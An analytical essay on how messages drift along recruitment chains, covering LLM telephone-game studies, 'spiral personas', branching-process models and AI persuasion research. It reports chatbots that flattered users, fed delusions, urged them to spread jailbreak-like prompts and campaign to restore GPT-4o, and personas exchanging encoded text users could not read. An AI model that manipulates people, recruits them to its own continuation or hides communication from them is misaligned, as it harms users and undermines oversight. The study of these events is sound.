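The instruction researchers give the models can create or remove much of the reported distortion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, repeated a telephone game in which 15 copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relayed a message. The original experimenters had told the models to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster.

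The critique also tested telling the models to be as inaccurate as possible, and the results did not differ significantly from those with no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079). The difference only narrowly missed significance, so this is weak evidence that the two conditions are equivalent. The effect of removing the instruction to be accurate is much clearer.

The same point applies to the library story, where Ghafouri and Ferrara told Gemini to share the "important parts", which encourages leaving details out. A model told to keep every detail would probably have kept more than 34% of them. In practice, Ana is more likely to ask for a short or friendly message than an exact one.

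| | Models that did the retelling | Longest chain | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 50 steps | Rephrase, take inspiration or continue |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 100 loops | Translate or rephrase |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 100 steps | Share the important parts |
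| *The PIMMUR Principles* | GPT-3.5 | 15 steps | Relay the message |

All of these models are now out of date. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but they often recognise the purpose of an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* showed six recent models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from 576 simulation studies, and the models identified the experiment's purpose 65% of the time. In a smaller pilot, older models did so 51% of the time. Such recognition is a problem for experimenters because a model that recognises a telephone game may not treat the message as it would treat Ben's email.

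### Spiral personas

In these experiments, researchers decided what the models would pass on. In 2025, chatbots also began to write the messages that started chains. People posted these messages and encouraged others to get similar ones from their own chatbots.

In the LessWrong essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes hundreds of Reddit posts of this kind. A persona is the character a chatbot takes on in conversation, and Lopez calls the ones in these posts "spiral personas" because they wrote constantly about spirals. They presented themselves as newly awakened minds. Their users often named them, formed friendships or romances with them, and posted on their behalf.

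Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She found only a few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts. Her method also over-represents people who spread the messages, because she had no way of finding people who kept the conversations private. Her report that users typically took up projects to promote their persona may partly reflect how she found them.

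Lopez saw almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, then a few cases, then a surge at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so the model's release can't explain the timing. She suspects that an update on March 27 started the surge. Another update, on April 10, let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations and may have helped, but it came slightly too late to be the cause. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The company restored the model within days, and new cases continued to appear.

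The projects usually combined several activities. Some users published prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others saved a description of their own persona so it could continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Many started forums or websites, posted long mystical manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. According to Lopez, most of the prompts described or evoked the kind of persona to be spread and also resembled jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its usual restrictions. Lopez tried a few on the newer ChatGPT 5, and they produced a persona of roughly the right type about half the time.

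### How many people, and what they believed

TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* summarises a report on the movement that The Verge published in August 2026. It gives Lopez's estimate as about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and describes the number as uncertain. In the comments under her essay, Lopez gave a range of about 2,000 to tens of thousands and called it a guess. The 10,000 figure is within that range, but it is 87 times the number of cases she had recorded.

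One commenter thought that more than a million people could be affected, since most people write little or nothing online. That estimate assumes the personas didn't make their users more likely to post. Lopez replied that perhaps 30% of the accounts were new, which suggests that some people joined Reddit for this purpose.

Even an exact count of accounts would not show how many readers they won over. Lopez reports that ordinary forums quickly shut these posts down, which often led users to create their own. There, two personas sometimes held long conversations while their users copied the messages back and forth. Such a forum can look busy while attracting few newcomers. Lopez gives no figures for how many people a typical account recruited.

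It is also unclear whether these people had all joined the same thing. Lopez wrote that she didn't yet know how much of a shared ideology there was, rather than similar themes. Some personas rejected the spiral, apparently because their users did. Personas that wrote plans for a new civilisation tended to invent their own doctrines, though they were usually friendly about one another's.

Some messages carried little definite content. In a small test, Lopez showed several chatbots a message made of emoji and other symbols and asked what it meant. Most of the answers touched on freedom of thought and the value of community but differed on nearly everything else, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in the message. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous can check what the Twelve Steps say in a book, but users of spiral personas had no common text, and each could ask a chatbot for a version that suited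 them.

### Copying or separate generation

The recurring themes could have spread from person to person, or similar models could have produced them separately for thousands of people who had never heard of one another. In the second case, the resemblance would not be evidence of how well people pass on a message, because no one would have passed one on.

Users certainly copied some material. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with somebody else's prompt. Some users also moved their persona to another company's chatbot, frequently at the persona's suggestion. Themes shared across chatbots are therefore weaker evidence of separate generation than they seem. Gizmodo reports that users of several companies' chatbots kept meeting the same ideas, such as recursion, resonance and fractals. If people carried text from one chatbot to another, similar themes would appear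 on both even if only one had produced them unprompted.

Other evidence does favour separate generation. Lopez mentions users who were upset to see their insights in other people's posts and assumed that somebody had stolen them. According to TechRepublic, The Verge's report traces the phenomenon largely to long personal exchanges in which users asked chatbots about their identity, consciousness or beliefs. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small who was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays in spring 2025 when it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes" and that she was 42,000 years old. She was sceptical at first, but the story, which came to include "spiral time", gradually began to feel real. If Small had read no spiral posts beforehand, the theme must have come from the model.

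The experiments with chains make separate generation plausible, since models can make very different texts more alike. However, they don't predict the mystical, effusive style of the spiral personas, as Gemini made relayed messages shorter and calmer. Long, intimate conversations are much more open-ended than relaying a news story, and open-ended tasks let models impose their own tendencies the most.

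A commenter on Lopez's essay suggested a mixture of the two explanations, by analogy with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Prions can do this without carrying much information because the other proteins already had the potential to misfold. Similarly, a shared prompt might trigger a tendency the model already has. People would then be copying the trigger, and the model would supply nearly everything that followed.

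Better evidence could separate these accounts:

| Evidence | Expected if people copied the themes | Expected if models generated them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs from before a user saw any spiral posts | No spiral themes | Spiral themes already present |
| Arbitrary details, such as invented names or mistakes | Shared by people who read one another's posts | Different for each user |
| Dates of the first cases | Spread outwards from a few early posters | Many unconnected cases soon after an update |
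| Long conversations on new accounts, without a shared prompt | Themes rare | Themes common |

Only the dates are available so far, and they suggest that the models played a role. Word of mouth alone can't easily explain a sudden surge in April, mostly among users of one model. But Lopez worked out the dates from public posts, and a few popular posts at the right moment could have produced a similar pattern.

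Chat logs would be more decisive evidence of where the spiral themes came from, but researchers would also need to know what each user had read before the conversation began. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined related conversations in which users and chatbots developed delusions together. To repeat the conversations on new accounts, researchers would need the version of GPT-4o that people were using in April 2025.

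Future cases will be harder to classify. Many of the manifestos that users posted were explicitly intended to get into the training data of later models. If this works, a model could learn spiral themes from earlier users and produce them for someone who has never seen them. The themes would then have passed down a chain even though that person copied nothing.

For now, the most likely account is that the models supplied the themes and people spread prompts that made those themes appear more often. Neither process requires a shared doctrine, which may be why nobody has clearly identified one.

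### Objections to the parasite comparison

Lopez compares many of these personas to parasites because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and led the users to help create more personas. She stresses that a biological parasite need not intend anything. In the comments, the writer nostalgebraist objected that the comparison leaves out what the users believed. On this view, someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and "misguided altruism" describes this better than parasitism. An account of Christianity that treated the Bible as a text infecting its readers would likewise leave out what those readers believed.

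Another commenter defended the comparison by arguing that claims can spread whether or not they are true. Nostalgebraist replied that this still depends on why people choose to repeat them, so a theory that ignores beliefs can't predict which messages will succeed. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of importance. Others suspected the users had already felt important or overlooked, and that the chatbots had strengthened the feeling.

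Another objection is that prompts could evolve. If people copy the prompts that work best, with small changes, the prompts could gradually become better at spreading, much as posts on Facebook did. One commenter doubted that the personas had yet completed even one cycle of reproduction, which would have left no time for such selection. Another pointed to earlier chatbot characters, including Microsoft's "Sydney", and argued that similar feedback had begun well before 2025. Whether personas can evolve this way depends partly on how much of a persona passes from one chatbot to the next. If the prompt is only a trigger, an improvement in one persona will not carry over to the personas it inspires.

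### Recruitment by chatbots and by their users

A chatbot recruits when its messages persuade the user to do something for it. TechRepublic reports that chatbots told some users they had a special role and encouraged them to spread the ideas to other people and chatbots. When users recruit others, that is a separate step. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone on people "working in tandem" to spread the message through Reddit and Discord.

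Suppose Ana's chatbot convinces her that it is conscious, and she posts a prompt for others to try. Ben uses the prompt, and his own chatbot makes much the same claim. Ana has recruited Ben, but nearly everything he hears afterwards comes from a chatbot that has no contact with hers. If the persona of Ana's chatbot started the chain, Ben is a second-generation recruit, and that persona can reach him only through Ana. He may end up serving a different persona with different demands.

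If Ben had met his persona without seeing Ana's post, he would be a first-generation recruit in a chain of his own. Ten thousand people like him could post about the same themes without any of them recruiting another. Lopez does not trace a chain from one user to a second and then a third, so we can't tell from her cases how often the message reached a third user.

Users who relayed messages between personas sometimes copied them exactly. In one exchange that Lopez describes, two chatbots switched to encoded text that their users probably couldn't read, but the users kept passing it on with very high accuracy. When Lopez decoded part of it, she found statements in favour of non-violence and preserving life.

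The most successful collective action was the campaign that persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. Lopez credits the model with inspiring the campaign. But many users had experienced the model's withdrawal as the death of a friend or lover, and would probably have campaigned even if no chatbot had asked them to.

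## Measuring and calculating how far control reaches

Suppose the organiser of the bus campaign has personally recruited 100 people, all of them faithful. Each recruit brings in 1.5 others on average (*R* = 1.5), and a faithful recruiter produces a faithful recruit 80% of the time (*f* = 0.8). These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The model also assumes that *R* and *f* never change, that strayed members recruit as fast as faithful ones, and that a strayed member never produces a faithful recruit. Then

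*people in generation n = 100 × R^(n−1)*

*faithful people in generation n = 100 × (Rf)^(n−1)*

*faithful share of generation n = f^(n−1)*

The third generation has 225 people, of whom 144 (64%) are faithful. The faithful share shrinks by the same fraction at each step, as in Williamson's αⁿ.

The number of faithful people grows only if *Rf* is more than 1. Here it is 1.2, so each generation has more faithful members than the last, even though they make up a smaller share of the campaign. If *f* were 0.6, *Rf* would be 0.9, and the number of faithful members would fall to 81 by the third generation. That generation would still have 225 people in total, so an organiser who counted only the total couldn't tell the two cases apart.

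### How realistic the inputs are

An *R* of 1.5 is high for an ordinary appeal. In *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, Iribarren and Moro (2011) tracked campaigns that reached 31,183 people in eleven European countries. The campaigns encouraged people to recommend a company's newsletter to friends, with a laptop as a lottery prize. Only 8.36% of those who received a recommendation passed it on, sending 2.96 each on average, so *R* was about 0.25. According to *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011), none of the campaigns reached an *R* of 1. At 0.25, the organiser's 100 recruits would bring in 25 people, who would bring in six, so the campaign would be nearly over by the third generation, however faithful its members were.

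The same kind of arithmetic accurately predicted the size of the newsletter chains. The people who started them sent an average of 2.51 recommendations, which gives an expected chain of 1 + 2.51/(1 − 0.246), or 4.33 people. The actual average was 4.34.

Assuming that *R* stays constant is less safe. *Social influence aggregation on Weibo* examined how posts spread on the Chinese social network. Even in the group of cascades that kept spreading longest, the person who started a cascade directly reached 49 others on average, while people one step away reached 0.52 each and people two steps away reached 0.32, so a single average would not describe any of these steps.

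The evidence is mixed on whether *f* is constant. Adamic and colleagues found that the mutation rates of copied Facebook posts hardly changed over time. But the conversations about triclosan lost most of their content at the first two positions.

The model may also suit some requests better than others. It is a branching process, in which each person independently brings in some number of new people. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* reports that such models explain small cascades and simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, better than complex contagion, in which people need encouragement from several others. Chloe might write one letter because Ben asked her, but she would probably want to see other neighbours involved before committing for years.

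### Adding correction

The organiser can also win back recruits who have strayed, for example by emailing them. Let *k* be the fraction of strayed recruits in each generation who become faithful again before they recruit anyone. If *p* is the faithful share of one generation, a share *fp* of the next starts out faithful and the remaining 1 − *fp* has strayed. Restoring a fraction *k* of the strayed gives

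*p(next) = fp + k(1 − fp)*

The share stops changing when *p(next)* equals *p*, which happens at

*p = k/(1 − f(1 − k))*

With *f* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.25, another assumption, the share settles at 62.5% instead of falling to zero.

| Generation | People | Faithful, no correction | Faithful share, no correction | Faithful share, *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 80% | 85% |
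| 3 | 225 | 144 | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 338 | 173 | 51% | 71% |
| 5 | 506 | 207 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 3,844 | 516 | 13% | 63% |

Correction also changes the condition for growth. If *R* is 1.2 and *f* is 0.8, *Rf* is 0.96, so without correction the faithful eventually die out. With a constant *k* above zero, they eventually grow as fast as the whole campaign, because strayed members keep recruiting people whom the organiser can correct.

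The timing of corrections matters a great deal in the long run. If the organiser reaches Chloe only after she has recruited three friends, she may accept the correction, but her friends have already learned her version. When every correction comes this late, the share settles at *k*, which is 25%. The difference is small at first (63% in the fourth generation, compared with 71%), so an organiser could easily underestimate the effect of the delay.

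Keeping *k* constant also takes more work with each generation. In the second generation 30 people stray, and the organiser has to restore seven or eight of them. By the tenth, about 1,900 have strayed and the organiser has to restore some 480. A mailing list can grow to that size with little extra effort, but *k* would fall towards zero for an organiser who relies on home visits.

Keeping the faithful share at 90% would require raising *k* from 0.25 to 0.64, or leaving *k* at 0.25 and raising *f* to 0.96. PMTO, whose scores held steady after the second generation, invested heavily in both training and correction.

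### A race between two versions

Like sellers who exaggerate, strayed members may recruit faster than faithful ones. A campaign to stop the council scrapping every bus in town will probably attract people more easily than one about the evening timetable. Suppose the faithful version has an *R* of 1.2 and turns into the exaggerated version in 10% of handovers. The exaggerated version has an *R* of 1.5 and never turns back. The 10% is close to the mutation rate of the Facebook post about health care (11%), though many of those edits were trivial. The two values of *R* are invented. If *F* and *E* are the numbers of people in a generation who hold each version, then

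*F(next) = 1.2 × 0.9 × F = 1.08F*

*E(next) = 1.5E + 1.2 × 0.1 × F = 1.5E + 0.12F*

| Generation | Faithful | Exaggerated | Exaggerated share | Exaggerated share if both had *R* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 108 | 12 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 117 | 31 | 21% | 19% |
| 4 | 126 | 60 | 32% | 27% |
| 5 | 136 | 106 | 44% | 34% |
| 6 | 147 | 175 | 54% | 41% |
| 10 | 200 | 1,041 | 84% | 61% |

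The exaggerated version reaches about 32% in the fourth generation. Five of those percentage points come from its faster recruiting, and the rest come from mutation alone. In a short chain, the organiser would therefore gain more from preventing mistakes than from making the faithful version more attractive, although the recruiting advantage matters more in later generations.

The organiser would not notice the problem from the totals. The faithful version gains members in every generation, and the campaign's growth rate rises from 20% in the first step to 30% in the fourth, so the organiser might naturally conclude that the original message was catching on.

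*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* analyses a similar race between two versions on networks, where either can turn into the other. It found that models with only one version could predict whether a large outbreak was possible and how big it would be, but gave the wrong probability of one happening.

To see why, suppose we change the example so that the faithful version has an *R* of only 0.9, which means it would die out by itself, and the chain starts with one person. If the number of recruits per person varies randomly around the average (following a Poisson distribution), the chain has about an 18% chance of taking off. A model with a single version and an *R* of 1.5 would give a 58% chance. The chance is lower with two versions because somebody has to exaggerate the message before the chain dies out. Most such chains would stay small and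 mostly faithful, but nearly everyone in the few that became large would hold the exaggerated version.

### What a late generation reveals about the original message

Even when many members have strayed, it may be possible to work out what the originator said by comparing their accounts. Suppose the message is a simple yes or no, such as whether to accept the council's compromise, and each handover reverses it with probability ε. Nobody corrects the mistakes. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, asked whether someone who sees every answer in a late generation, but none of the earlier ones, can recover the original. If each person recruits *b* others, the generation still reveals something about the message, however late it is, when

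*b(1 − 2ε)² > 1*

Below this threshold, the accuracy of the best possible guess approaches that of a coin toss. Other researchers had already solved the case in which everyone recruits the same number of people. Evans and colleagues extended the result to irregular trees by replacing *b* with a measure of how much the tree branches.

The term 1 − 2ε can be read as the probability that a recruit copies the recruiter's answer exactly. The remaining recruits, a fraction 2ε, ignore that answer and toss a coin. The coin reverses the answer half the time, so the overall chance of a reversal is ε. With ε at 0.1, 80% of recruits copy and 20% toss a coin.

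Mossel's *Survey* gives a short argument that helps explain why the term is squared. Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1. If the originator said yes, the total for generation *n* averages *bⁿ(1 − 2ε)ⁿ*. If everyone's errors were independent, chance would typically move the total by about the square root of the number of people, or *b^(n/2)*. The average outgrows this variation when *√b × (1 − 2ε)* is more than 1, and squaring that gives the condition.

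In a real tree, everybody below Ana inherits her mistake. The errors are therefore not independent, and even an enormous generation can't establish the original message with certainty. With two recruits each and ε at 0.1, the condition is met (2 × 0.8² = 1.28), and a lower bound in Evans and colleagues' paper implies that the best guess is right at least 72% of the time, however late the generation. It can't do better than 90%, because all the information came through two first-generation recruits, and somebody who questioned both of them directly would be right only 90% of the time.

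Individuals are less reliable than the crowd. The chance that one person in generation *n* has the right answer is *(1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2*, which is 76% in the third generation, 55% in the tenth and 51% in the twentieth. The crowd does better because a slight lean towards the right answer shows up clearly among thousands of people, but the lean doesn't help any of them know whether their own answer is right. A historian could use it to establish what the founder wanted, but the organiser already knows the message and needs people to act on it. In the tenth generation, 45% of them would do the opposite.

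How an investigator combines the answers also matters. According to Mossel, a simple majority vote across the generation works under the same condition as the best possible method. Another method works back up the tree, using the recruits' answers to infer what each recruiter believed. When each recruiter has two recruits, this method fails once ε reaches 12.5%, whereas the vote works up to about 14.6%. An organiser surveying members may therefore do better to count individual answers than to ask each recruiter to summarise a branch.

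*Broadcasting on Random Trees* (Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel, 2026) studies trees that grow unevenly. An observer sees everyone's answer, including those of the earliest members, but doesn't know who came first. If each newcomer joins through a randomly chosen member, a majority vote is wrong at most eight times as often as a single handover. With an error rate of 1% per handover, the vote is therefore wrong at most 8% of the time. At 10% per handover, the upper limit is 80%, which is too high to be useful.

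A yes-or-no message is hard to recover partly because independent mistakes produce the same wrong answer. Lee (2026), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, considered messages with a very large number of possible versions, where independent mistakes rarely match. If people on two separate branches give the same version, they almost certainly inherited it from someone above them both. The condition for recovering the message then becomes *dλ > 1*, where *d* is the average number of recruits and *λ* is the chance of an exact copy. This has the same form as *Rf > 1*.

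If each person recruits 1.5 others and the message is copied 80% of the time, *dλ* is 1.2, and an investigator would have some chance of recovering an unusual slogan from a very late generation. A yes-or-no message would be lost, because 1.5 × 0.8² is 0.96, which is below 1. Lee shows that recovery can work even when almost every individual report is wrong. This requires the mistakes to be scattered, but retold messages tend to drift towards what people already believe. If residents on different branches each decide that the council must be scrapping every bus, their agreement will look like evidence of what the organiser said.

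### An experiment to estimate *R*, *f* and *k*

Researchers could estimate these quantities with a harmless task, such as mapping a town's street trees. The instruction would include the kinds of detail recruits may lose: photograph one tree, only on public land, and log its location, but not if the tree has a yellow tag, and probably before the end of the month. Participants would know they were in a study and could leave at any time.

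The researchers would recruit the first generation themselves, and each of these recruits would start a separate chain. Every participant would get three numbered invitation codes, like the coupons in respondent-driven sampling, and recruitment would stop after the third generation. The researchers would randomly assign whole chains to one of two arms, ideally in different towns so that members of the two arms don't talk to each other. In the no-contact arm, later recruits would hear only from their recruiter. In the direct-contact arm, the researchers would also send each new recruit the original instruction before that person receives any codes.

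Two weeks after recruitment ends, the experimenters would change the task from trees to benches. They would tell only the first generation about the change in the no-contact arm, and everyone in the other arm. This would test whether recruits follow a new instruction as well as how faithfully they keep to the old one.

Each participant would receive separate scores for understanding, from a short quiz, and for action, from the entries on the map.

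| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| *R* | New recruits divided by possible recruiters, separately for each generation, once everyone has had time to recruit |
| *f* | Share of faithful recruits among those whose recruiter was faithful, before any direct contact |
| *k* | Share of strayed recruits who become faithful after direct contact, minus the share who recover without it |

The subtraction for *k* is necessary because a quiz can itself lead people to check the instruction, so researchers would also have to repeat the quiz in the no-contact arm. The model assumes that recruiters who have strayed never produce faithful recruits. This is probably too pessimistic, and researchers should test it.

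A further group of volunteers would help separate forgetting from losses at the handover. They would receive the instruction directly, recruit nobody and take the quiz after the same delay. If third-generation recruits in the direct-contact arm understand the task as well as these volunteers but act on it less, the likely reason is that different sorts of people joined. Derex and colleagues made a similar comparison between 53 chains of four people, each of whom inherited the previous person's record of discoveries, and 59 people who went through four sessions using their own records.

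Getting enough third-generation recruits could be difficult. At the newsletter campaigns' *R* of 0.25, about 3,300 first-generation recruits would yield only 200 in the third. The researchers would probably have to pay people for recruiting, as respondent-driven surveys do, and their *R* would then be weak evidence about unpaid movements. Their estimates of *f* and *k* might apply better to those movements, though payment could affect these estimates too.

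Limiting everyone to three codes would also hide the effect of very active recruiters. One person in the newsletter campaigns sent 72 recommendations. Suppose nine faithful recruiters bring in one person each and get the message right 90% of the time, while a tenth brings in 31 and gets it right half the time. The average *R* is 4 and the average recruiter's *f* is 0.86. Multiplying them gives 3.4 faithful recruits per recruiter, but the group produces only 2.4. Anyone studying a real movement should count faithful recruits per faithful recruiter directly instead of multiplying two averages.

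### How dropout distorts the results

People who have misunderstood the task or lost interest in it are probably the least likely to finish the quiz. Suppose the true *f* is 0.8, and 90% of faithful recruits but only half of strayed ones finish it. Out of 100 recruits, the researchers hear from 72 who are faithful and 10 who have strayed, so they estimate *f* at 0.88. In the third generation, they would estimate the faithful share at 76% when it is actually 64%.

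Since the codes show who joined, the researchers can at least put limits on the error. Of the 100 people, 18 didn't reply, so *f* lies between 0.72 (if all 18 strayed) and 0.90 (if none did). Missing replies affect the action score less, because a person who logs no tree has failed to act, whatever the reason.

Dropout also makes chains look shorter. In an email experiment described in *On Small-World Networks* (2021), people tried to get a message to a stranger by forwarding it through acquaintances. Only 384 of 24,163 chains reached their target, and these averaged 4.05 steps. The researchers considered this average misleading and estimated that the typical length was five to seven steps. Long chains have more chances to break, so the completed ones are disproportionately short.

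*Modeling spatial social complex networks for dynamical processes* (2017) shows how strong this effect can be in a simulated search. When each person had a 10% chance of dropping out, the share of completed chains fell from 45% to 11%, and the average length of completed chains fell from 16 to 11.7 steps. A recruitment study that analysed only chains with a complete third generation would select unusually persistent people in the same way and overestimate *R* and probably *f*.

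Studying movements that are already large creates a similar bias. In the *Supporting Information* to a paper on chain letters, Golub and Jackson (2010) simulated email petitions in which each person led, on average, slightly fewer than one other to sign and forward the letter. Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010) quotes the main paper as saying that most of these simulated chains are very small and "have virtually no chance of being observed". The rare large ones closely matched the shape of real petitions, including one with 2,442 people in its reconstructed tree. A chain can therefore become very large by luck even when *R* is below 1.

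Researchers also found only about 70 copies of that petition and had to work out the rest of the tree from the names on them. In the simulations, this hid most of the branches, so someone who had recruited eight people might appear to have recruited one. The street-tree researchers could avoid both problems by registering every chain at the start, including those that produce no recruits. The results also depend on which chains are counted. Pickard and colleagues give the average number of recruits in the balloon contest as 0.80, but 0.93 if they leave out people who joined alone and recruited nobody.

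### People in the same chain share mistakes

If Ana mistakenly tells her recruits to log trees in private gardens, everyone below her may repeat the mistake. Thirty wrong answers on her branch are then evidence of only one bad handover. Treating them as independent can make a chance difference between the two arms look like a reliable effect of direct contact.

Respondent-driven surveys have the same problem. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance of the estimates was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. If this held for the street-tree study, 300 participants would provide as much information as 30 to 60 independent ones. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2015) cites further simulations in which 95% confidence intervals contained the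 true value only 40% to 70% of the time.

Rohe also found that the problem gets worse as a tree grows if *mλ² > 1*, where *m* is the average number of recruits and λ measures how strongly recruits resemble their recruiters. This is the same as the broadcasting condition, because a late generation that still carries traces of the original message also carries traces of chance errors near the top. With *m* at 2 and λ at 0.8, each new generation doubles the sample but reduces the typical error by only about 20%. Halving the error would take nearly nine times as many people, compared with four times in a simple random sample.

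The researchers should therefore treat each chain as one unit. The simplest way is to average the scores in each chain and compare these averages between the arms. *General regression methods for respondent-driven sampling data* describes another way, the tree bootstrap. It draws a random sample of the first-generation recruits, then of the people they recruited, and so on down the tree. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimates vary. The method tends to overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. For a fixed number of participants, many small chains would give more reliable estimates than a few large ones, because a single mistake near the top would affect fewer people.

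## Whether an AI could direct second- and third-generation recruits

Suppose the organiser of the bus campaign is an AI system that persuades Ana in a chat. Ana then recruits Ben, and Ben recruits Chloe, as before. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which an AI starts such a chain and then tries to direct the people at the end, so any answer has to combine research on persuading one person with evidence from chains that people started.

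### One originator talking to everyone

A human organiser relies on Ana and Ben because there isn't time to talk to everybody. In the earlier example, where each recruit brings in 1.5 others, the first five generations contain about 1,300 people. A 14-minute conversation with each of them would take one person about 300 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, and by then the campaign would have grown again. An AI system can hold many of these conversations at once. Ben would still have recruited Chloe, but the system could instruct her and every other recruit directly.

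The AI could start each conversation from the organiser's own text instead of Ben's memory of Ana's summary, so the condition about the timetable and the exception for Councillor Hale would not depend on anyone remembering to mention them. It could also ask Chloe what she thinks she has agreed to, correct her before she recruits anyone, and remind her the day before the vote. In the correction formula, *k* could stay high as the campaign grew. PMTO, the Norwegian programme for therapists, needs dozens of trainers and coaches to do comparable work.

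Some of these advantages are uncertain. Conversations about a fixed text may still vary, and users of the spiral personas could each get a version that suited them. An AI's memory can also fail over a long period, as it did in the best-documented case of an AI managing people.

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs staff told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *A real-life Terminator*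 (The Star, 2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. This doesn't show that a better model would have kept track of the policy, because the comparison was about the dismissal decision.

### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. Most of the groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much further people's ratings moved than the ratings of those who had a neutral chat.

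| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

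The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

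Recruits probably can't pass this kind of advantage down a chain. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and Ben will repeat only a few of them to Chloe. The AI would have to talk to Chloe directly to influence her as strongly as it influenced Ana.

Changing Chloe's opinion is also different from getting her to write a letter. In another experiment by the same team, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21p, and one with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7p. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations that lasted seven minutes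 on average raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in a second.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The finding about signatures is encouraging for an AI that wants to direct recruits, because Chloe has already joined.

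The effect may be smaller when the act takes effort. In one task, participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Writing a letter to a councillor is probably closer to the clicking task than to signing a form.

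### Whether the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

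Studies with shorter follow-ups find that more of the effect remains. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. The direction of the influence may also matter. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken others'. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If the same is true of recruits, it might be easier for an AI to weaken Chloe's commitment to a demand than to maintain it.

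These studies followed people who had been left alone since the conversation, and nobody reminded the donors before their second decision. An AI organiser would contact its recruits again, but it is not yet known whether repeated, open conversations can sustain an effect. Data on this are only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, is a dataset of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI in four rounds.

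Velez and colleagues tested repeated covert persuasion. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

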